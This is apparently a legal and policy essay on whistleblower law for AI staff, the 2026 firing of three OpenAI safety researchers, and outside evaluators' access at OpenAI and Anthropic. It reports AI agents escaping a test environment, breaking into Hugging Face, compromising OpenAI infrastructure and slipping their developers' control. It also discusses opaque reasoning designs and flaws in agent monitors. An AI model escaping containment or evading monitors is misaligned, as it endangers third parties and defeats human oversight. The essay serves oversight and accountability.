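The Directive does not protect people who report a danger that breaks none of the laws it covers. This gap matters less in Europe than in the United States, because the AI Act imposes broad duties on providers of the most capable models, who must assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55. A company that released a model knowing that it gave effective help with biological weapons, and did nothing about it, would probably break that duty. An employee who reported this would then be reporting a breach, and would not need a special rule for dangerous but lawful conduct.

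Some dangers would still fall outside the Directive. Article 55 places no duties on developers of less capable models, so the Directive would cover harm from such a model only if it involved a breach of some other rule. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. The AI Act mainly regulates what companies put on the EU market, and its preamble excludes some models used only for internal processes. Yet serious incidents can happen before a model reaches customers. Help Net Security reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The duty to manage systemic risk may cover testing of a model that the company later sells in Europe, but an engineer who saw such an incident involving a model never meant for sale would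 have a much weaker claim to protection.

The AI Office invites a broader range of reports through its tool than the Directive protects. AIWI quotes the invitation to report "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Someone who responds by reporting a real danger that breaks no rule could be protected only by the AI Office's confidentiality.

### The United Kingdom

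The Directive does not protect people who work in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, because the United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting it. They rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which covers workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not involve breaking any law, so a DeepMind researcher who feared that a lawful release would injure people could qualify. She may tell her employer or, under somewhat stricter conditions, a regulator on an official list. The conditions for going to the press are stricter still, but she may do so if, for example, she has already raised the matter with her employer and publication is reasonable in the circumstances.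 A contract can't prevent her from making a protected disclosure. The Act's test for dismissal is harder for her to meet than California's, because the disclosure must be the only or main reason for the dismissal, not just a contributing factor.

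## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They deny it and suspect that OpenAI punished them for arguing about safety or for working with outside researchers. No court has tested either account. On the known facts, California law would do little to protect what they told outsiders, but it might protect some of what they told executives.

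### The argument over readable reasoning

Since late 2024, AI companies have built reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps in a "chain of thought" before they answer. Staff can read these steps and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't do. In 2025, before either joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that companies should preserve this ability. OpenAI's researchers later used these steps to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

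Some new designs could make a model's written reasoning less informative. An ordinary model passes data through its layers once for each word or part of a word it writes, so it has to write out a long chain of reasoning and read it back. A recurrent model can pass its internal numbers through the same layers many times before writing anything. It may then solve harder problems while writing less, and people can't read the internal numbers the way they read text.

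In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

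OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face breach, and it named Korbak to the team working with METR. He says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang's best-known advocacy was signing the public July letter "Pacing the Frontier", which called for slower AI development.

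### The leak inquiry

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried publicly about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked what OpenAI had done to assess whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect oversight of its agents.

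Within weeks of the article, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

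Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and told the Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. His denial covers the leak to the press, not whether anyone at OpenAI had given him confidential information. All three researchers say they did not give him any.

OpenAI probably had a right to ask for the chats under California law. Section 980 of the Labor Code generally forbids employers from requesting employees' personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include text messages. But employers may request material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, as long as they use it only for that investigation or a related proceeding. The three researchers could still argue that OpenAI had no reasonable basis for suspecting them, or that investigators looked at more than the relevant chats.

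The dismissals were public by 1 October, when Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported that campaigners were alarmed. On 8 October the three researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership, and OpenAI answered the next day.

### What OpenAI and the researchers say

The researchers say that OpenAI gave its reasons only orally. By their accounts, it gave each of them a different one.

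| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with an outside party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed sensitive details |
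| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source of The Information's story, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Balesni considers the stated reasons a pretext. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

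OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which were to keep models monitorable, bring in outside assessors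 as promised, and let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or which written rule they broke. Its explanation of Wang's dismissal is particularly unclear. The company's first statement mentioned policies on "accessing and handling" information, but the spokeswoman later said that OpenAI did not object to her accessing the email. OpenAI may object to something she did afterwards, but it has not said what.

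The researchers' account also has gaps. They have not published the authorisation that Balesni describes or the messages to Greenblatt, some of which no longer exist. Without these, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI approved the use of Signal as well as the conversation, or whether the version of the proposal that Balesni shared contained no secrets. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Disappearing messages protect secrets if someone steals the phone, but they also stop an employer from checking what an employee sent.

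Much of both accounts could be true. Suppose OpenAI had a written rule against discussing sensitive work on unapproved apps, but safety staff routinely broke it and managers didn't object. The researchers would then have violated a clear policy while following normal working practice. A court would want to know why OpenAI enforced the rule against these three, and whether their arguments with management were part of the reason.

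### How California law would apply

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would cover all three as employees if they worked in California. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni probably qualify, because both helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Wang also worked in safety, but too little is public about her duties to tell whether she qualifies.

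The subject of their concerns is a bigger obstacle. Section 1102.5 protects reports of illegal conduct, and no law forbids companies from building a model whose reasoning people can't read. SB 53 protects some reports of danger, so Balesni could argue that such a model might escape human control and kill many people. OpenAI would reply that he was describing a general worry about future designs, not the "specific and substantial danger" that the law requires. He would have a stronger case if OpenAI had promised a level of monitoring in its published safety framework that the new design would prevent, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. Limiting METR's access, which Korbak complained about, would not normally break the law either, because OpenAI had no general legal duty to provide it.

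Neither statute protects messages to Greenblatt or METR. METR was investigating the breach with OpenAI's agreement, but it was neither a public authority nor part of the company. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The pending federal whistleblower bill would not protect the messages either. If they contained trade secrets, the federal immunity would not help, because it covers confidential disclosures only when they are made to officials or lawyers.

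Bullock was discussing what the three allegedly told outsiders. But Balesni also took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive, who could well count as having authority over him. Korbak also complained internally, though it isn't public to whom. Their best claim would therefore be that OpenAI fired them for these internal arguments and used the outside contacts as an excuse.

Under the test in *Lawson*, each researcher would first have to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The timing would help Balesni, because OpenAI fired him less than 90 days after he circulated the August proposal. Since 2024, section 98.6 of the Labor Code has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of activity that section 1102.5 protects. But he could use the presumption only after showing that the proposal was a protected report, and OpenAI could attribute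 the timing to the press leak that occurred between the proposal and the firing.

Korbak and Balesni's account of what OpenAI told them could hurt their case. Korbak says the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR. The law does not protect that conduct, so he would have to persuade the court that it was not the whole reason for his firing.

If he succeeded, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, and its treatment of other staff would matter a great deal. The security team also questioned other employees during the inquiry, and OpenAI has announced no other dismissals from it. If some of those employees had also used disappearing messages to talk to outside researchers but had never argued with management, OpenAI would have to explain why it kept them. That would be easy if it had found a secret design in a message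 from one of the three, but harder if it had found only that messages were missing, because missing messages don't prove a leak. OpenAI could still argue that deleting messages was itself a firing offence, but it would then have to show that it had fired other people for it.

OpenAI could also rely on the trade-secret exclusion in section 1102.5, but it would first have to show that a researcher had disclosed a secret.

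Wang may have a different claim. California's Labor Code forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to control their employees' political activities, and the state's Supreme Court held in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph* (1979) that political activities include supporting a cause. Signing a public letter that called for an international slowdown of AI development would probably count. It would be hard to show that OpenAI fired her for signing, because more than a thousand people at AI companies signed the same letter.

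### Congress and the courts

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was already questioning OpenAI when the dismissals became public. In August he had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. In his view, neither company had answered fully, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

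On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers" he had fired. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and urged Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. No reply appears to be public.

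OpenAI could legally ignore the letter because its authors, as members of the minority, could not issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will gain that power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A committee could then subpoena the policies that OpenAI says the three researchers violated and the results of the company's inquiry.

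No lawsuit or agency complaint by the three researchers appears to be public either, and no tribunal has ruled on the dismissals. We can infer little from this about the strength of their case, because they have a year to complain to California's Labor Commissioner and generally longer to sue under section 1102.5.

In a related case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over how it tested and monitored its models. In the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents.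 The introduction does not mention the dismissals. Section 1102.5 protects OpenAI staff who tell Bonta what happened in those tests if they reasonably believe that the company broke the law.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times on 29 September that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months before the breach. Their report is also available as The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The House Democrats repeated the story in their October letter, but they cited The New York Times, so the letter is not independent confirmation.

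The reporters had seen messages in which the employees said that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the version published by DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers, whom the newspaper did not name, said that OpenAI then added no security protocols. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

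The messages are good evidence that executives received a warning and put the release schedule first. They are weaker evidence that acting on the warning would have prevented the breach, because it isn't publicly known whether the employees were writing about the tests the agents later escaped from. The Democrats also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its 31 August reply to Casar.

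These employees had a better claim to legal protection for their emails than the three researchers had for their messages to outsiders, because they wrote to people who could fix the problem. Speaking to the Times was not protected. Even for the emails to be protected, the employees would have had to reasonably believe that the poor monitoring was illegal, or dangerous enough to meet SB 53's definition. Bonta's lawsuit should make it easier for others to defend a belief that inadequate monitoring is illegal, since the state's chief law officer now argues that it broke the law.

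Their choice of channel may also have made the warning easier to dismiss. Reports made through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires must generally reach the board, but the law does not require executives to pass on an ordinary email.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before, firing Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. It was not clear what information they had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people.

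Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that foreign spies, especially from China, could steal OpenAI's model weights and research secrets. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and the personnel department formally warned him for doing so. He told Patel that the alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. By his account, OpenAI told him that it fired him rather than warning him again because of the memo. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

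Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's. Both men say they removed secrets from a safety document before sharing it with outside researchers, and both lost their jobs after arguing with the company's leadership. A critic of OpenAI could conclude that the company has repeatedly used leak inquiries to remove awkward employees. But Aschenbrenner's dismissal also weakens the researchers' claim that open contact with outside experts had been normal at OpenAI until late September 2026, and it gave anyone who remembered it a reason to get permission in writing.

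If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he had unusually direct evidence that his internal memo about security contributed to his dismissal. That evidence was of limited use in 2024, because section 1102.5 would have protected the memo only if he reasonably believed he was reporting a violation of law. SB 53 might protect a similar memo today if its author could connect the poor security to one of the law's narrowly defined catastrophic risks.

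### Evidence of a chilling effect

The three researchers say their dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that people at OpenAI were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that the company was spreading vague rumours internally to discredit the three, and that the lesson for everyone still there was that they "could be next, without being told why".

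So far this is second-hand evidence from people in dispute with the company. No current employee appears to have confirmed it by name. That would be unsurprising whether or not employees are frightened, since frightened employees would not want to give their names and others would have no particular reason to come forward.

The claim is still plausible. An employee who knows only that her colleagues talked to METR or Redwood and then lost their jobs can't tell what specific conduct to avoid, so the safest thing she can do is stop talking to both. OpenAI could reduce this fear without naming anyone by telling staff which kinds of message and which apps its rules prohibit. It may have done so internally, but its public statements don't include that detail.

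Better evidence may come later. Assessors who work with OpenAI could report whether staff answer their questions less freely than before. OpenAI also knows how many reports its internal channels received before and after September, though a rise or fall could have other causes, such as the Hugging Face breach.

Fear might also lead employees to go to the press. Korbak and Balesni dealt with a known researcher, partly through channels that the company could inspect. The employees who talked to The New York Times did so anonymously, and no public report suggests that OpenAI has identified them. An employee who thinks semi-official contact is riskier than an anonymous leak may choose the leak. That is worse for OpenAI's secrets, because the recipient has not agreed to protect them.

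### The case for secrecy

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs. A company may spend a great deal to discover that a design works, and a rival who learns of it can skip many failed experiments. Greenblatt's position increased the risk, because he was drafting a proposal for the whole industry while examining OpenAI's logs for METR. He could have passed something on without being dishonest, since anyone who discusses the same problem with several competitors may find it hard to remember what they learned from whom.

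Keeping designs secret can also help safety. If an opaque design makes models much more capable, rivals who hear about it may copy it, leaving more companies with models they can't monitor. Pachocki raised this worry after The Information's report. The researchers wanted companies to agree not to build such models, and a leak showing that one company had gained from building them could make that agreement harder to reach.

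Spying by insiders is also a plausible danger. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, relaying a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, describes the October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in a room where executives met. A court has not decided whether he is guilty. A company with reason to suspect its own staff will scrutinize self-deleting messages.

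However, sources told NDTV that employees with access to OpenAI's source code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. Independent security researchers also told The New York Times that they had found flaws letting them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. If these accounts are right, many people could have learned about Astra's design, and contact with Greenblatt was a weak reason to suspect any one of them. OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, which would mean that fewer people could have known about the design.

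### Rules for talking to outside assessors

Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may deal with outside assessors. Anthropic announced a version of such rules in autumn 2026, when it gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. It told its employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories that include model architectures. An Anthropic researcher therefore doesn't have to guess whether a manager would approve of discussing a subject with METR.

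OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, described its terms in a passage that thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This prevents one mistaken employee from putting a false claim into a published report. But Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard to ask for an attestation, and if only a few people knew the fact, OpenAI may be able to work out who spoke. The rule therefore needs a promise that OpenAI won't try to identify or punish the employee.

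A good set of rules would tell staff which subjects they may discuss, which apps they may use, how long they must keep the messages, and who can approve exceptions in writing. If OpenAI had given Korbak such rules, he would have known whether he could message Greenblatt on Signal, and the company could have pointed to the exact rule he broke. The rules would strengthen OpenAI's position in court if it enforced them equally, but enforcing them only against critics would weaken that position.

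Balesni's case is harder because he was discussing an industry proposal with Greenblatt, who was also a contractor on METR's investigation. Rules for assessors would cover Greenblatt's work for METR but not necessarily his discussion of the proposal, so OpenAI would also need a policy on sharing drafts with outside experts. Neither policy would settle the dispute about Wang's access to an executive's email.

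An exception for model architectures would also cover the subject that most worried the three researchers. A company that lets staff discuss anything except design could keep an assessor from learning that more of its next model's reasoning will be hidden. The company could avoid this and still protect the design by letting staff describe the design's effects. An engineer could tell the assessor that the new model writes down far fewer of its steps than the old one, and the assessor could then test the model without knowing how it works.

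## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. They can read unpublished source code and training records, question the engineers responsible for them, and publish their findings within limits their organisation agreed to beforehand. Their rights come from a contract that the company signed voluntarily. Whistleblower law adds little, because the company isn't their employer. SB 53 does not cover them, and the current version of the pending federal bill would usually give them no claim against the developer.

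A company can still retaliate against outside evaluators. OpenAI can't demote a researcher from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, but it can decline to invite METR again. If OpenAI ended an agreement early, METR could sue for breach of contract, but would struggle to show a financial loss. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR would also have to consider how other developers would react to the lawsuit.

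### Four sets of terms

METR and other evaluators agreed to four quite different arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. The publication terms in the last row are Apollo Research's.

| Arrangement | People | Duration | Access | What the company may redact | May the evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI | Three | Six days on site, from 29 July to mid-August | Logs of some agents from one week, readable only in OpenAI's offices | Unclear | Unclear |
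| METR and Redwood Research pilot at OpenAI | Two | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR at Anthropic | Six | Announced 15 October | Much the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and they may dispute them |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Six from Apollo | Four months for Apollo | Selected models, code, data, records and staff, depending on the assessment | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

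Access and time were the main constraints on the Hugging Face inquiry. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice. Cotra said that their view of the incident changed greatly over the six days, and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had stopped at two days, METR might have published a much less accurate account in good faith.

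OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the week of the breach, although the incident lasted two months. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. OpenAI covered the whole period in less depth in its own report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the much broader role METR had proposed for outside experts, who would lead or closely review such investigations, run the models involved and analyse the training data.

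The pilot at OpenAI gave evaluators wider access but let them publish less. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* adds that they did not intend the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

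Keeping the details private was reasonable, since a public list of security holes would help attackers. The ban on independently disclosing redactions is harder to defend. A reader of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed nothing or removed the most serious finding. When evaluators are free to disclose redactions and mention none, readers can assume that nothing important was removed.

California's SB 53 already requires more openness about redactions in companies' own safety documents. A frontier developer that redacts one must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction is meant to protect, and keep the original text for five years. The rule doesn't cover outside evaluators' reports, so OpenAI could ask METR and Redwood to accept a restriction that the law would not allow in OpenAI's own published safety framework.

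METR obtained much better terms from Anthropic in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. METR may also question redactions publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Reports differ on whether METR may see the architecture of Anthropic's models. The Reuters report lists architecture, customer data and legally privileged information as off limits. A shorter CNA report from the same day and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* instead list all three as information that Anthropic may redact. Without seeing the architecture, an evaluator would have to infer from a model's behaviour how much of its reasoning people could still read.

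Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its findings.

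Bargaining probably explains some of METR's advantage. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. METR had accepted stricter terms in the spring for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which explains that the participating companies had to approve which non-public information METR could disclose.

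Anthropic compared its October arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But bank inspectors work for the government, so a bank can't choose them or send them away, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but it can publish its findings, whereas bank inspectors' reports are generally confidential.

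### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, under terms that gave Anthropic a much broader redaction right than the October arrangement. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text on uncutnews.ch, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether METR's findings depended substantially on the redacted information, and could also publish its overall conclusions about risk.

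Anthropic gave METR data on computing power, several stages of training and the test results of unreleased models, as well as its own forecasts for future models. METR also interviewed the staff responsible. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reported this and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

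METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months.

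### What a reader can still conclude

The benchmark result is the easiest of these findings to check. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that one model had jumped ahead while the underlying rate of progress stayed the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that the internal models' scores make that explanation untenable, but outsiders can't run those models to confirm the scores.

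The 80% figure is much harder to assess. To estimate how much of the acceleration AI had caused, METR had to judge how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and readers can't see most of the evidence for that judgement. The evidence they can see is weak. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because the polls were informal and one person's productivity doesn't translate directly into faster progress for a whole company.

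The conclusion about bottlenecks is weaker still. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, and METR said its understanding of several possible bottlenecks had changed more than once as it learned more. A reader can reasonably conclude that well-informed outsiders looked for an obvious barrier and didn't find one, but not that no barrier exists.

Readers have little basis for trusting these judgements except METR's competence and honesty. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal given the stakes. Even an honest evaluator could be wrong, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

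Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is useful because he has access to the redacted evidence. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors may have welcomed news of faster research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also mentions METR's finding that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had read both the public and private versions. Anthropic had little to gain from this finding, so its publication is good evidence that METR could criticise the company despite the redactions.

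### Evidence from conversations with staff

Staff can tell an evaluator about problems that nobody wrote down. Apollo can publish what they say only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring tool for a week in August. Apollo could check the monitoring records for a gap and publish any it found without relying on the engineer. But OpenAI gives Apollo access only to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If the August records fell outside those limits, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer had said.

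The rule guards against an engineer's mistake, and an attestation also makes the company responsible for the statement. OpenAI could face a penalty under SB 53 if it attested to something materially false about catastrophic risk, whereas an engineer's casual remark would not usually expose it to one.

OpenAI also selects which employees may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest candidates. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, says that if any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee would therefore have to let OpenAI know that she wants to talk, even if she wants to report something embarrassing. Some may hesitate, since OpenAI had dismissed three researchers less than two months earlier in a dispute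 partly about their outside contacts.

METR had proposed a better arrangement on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Publishing a fact few people knew could still expose the source, but a private interview would let an employee speak before deciding whether the information was worth that risk. Anthropic's instruction to its staff to share information with METR partly meets these requests.

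### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to let in independent evaluators, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors on 16 November. It promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the needs of each evaluation, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

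Critics said this fell well short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Evaluators with access to Slack could discover problems they didn't know to ask about.

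OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they had learned informally. These provisions are useful, but an ordinary employee can talk to a colleague on another team without asking the company first.

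The published terms don't amount to employee-like access, as critics say. OpenAI may not have abandoned the pledge, since it called the agreements a first phase. Thezvi noted, though, that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating to a weaker commitment.

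The four assessments also differ in how independent they are. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of its findings. Thezvi thought Goodfire's work sounded like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on OpenAI than an assessment written mainly for outside readers.

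Even Anthropic does not give outside evaluators quite the access an employee has, because its own researchers know the architecture of the models they build. But METR has broader access there than any of the four assessors appears to have at OpenAI, and stronger rights over what it publishes than Apollo has.

### Why the companies redact

Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to redact. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that explaining exactly what was driving Anthropic's speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

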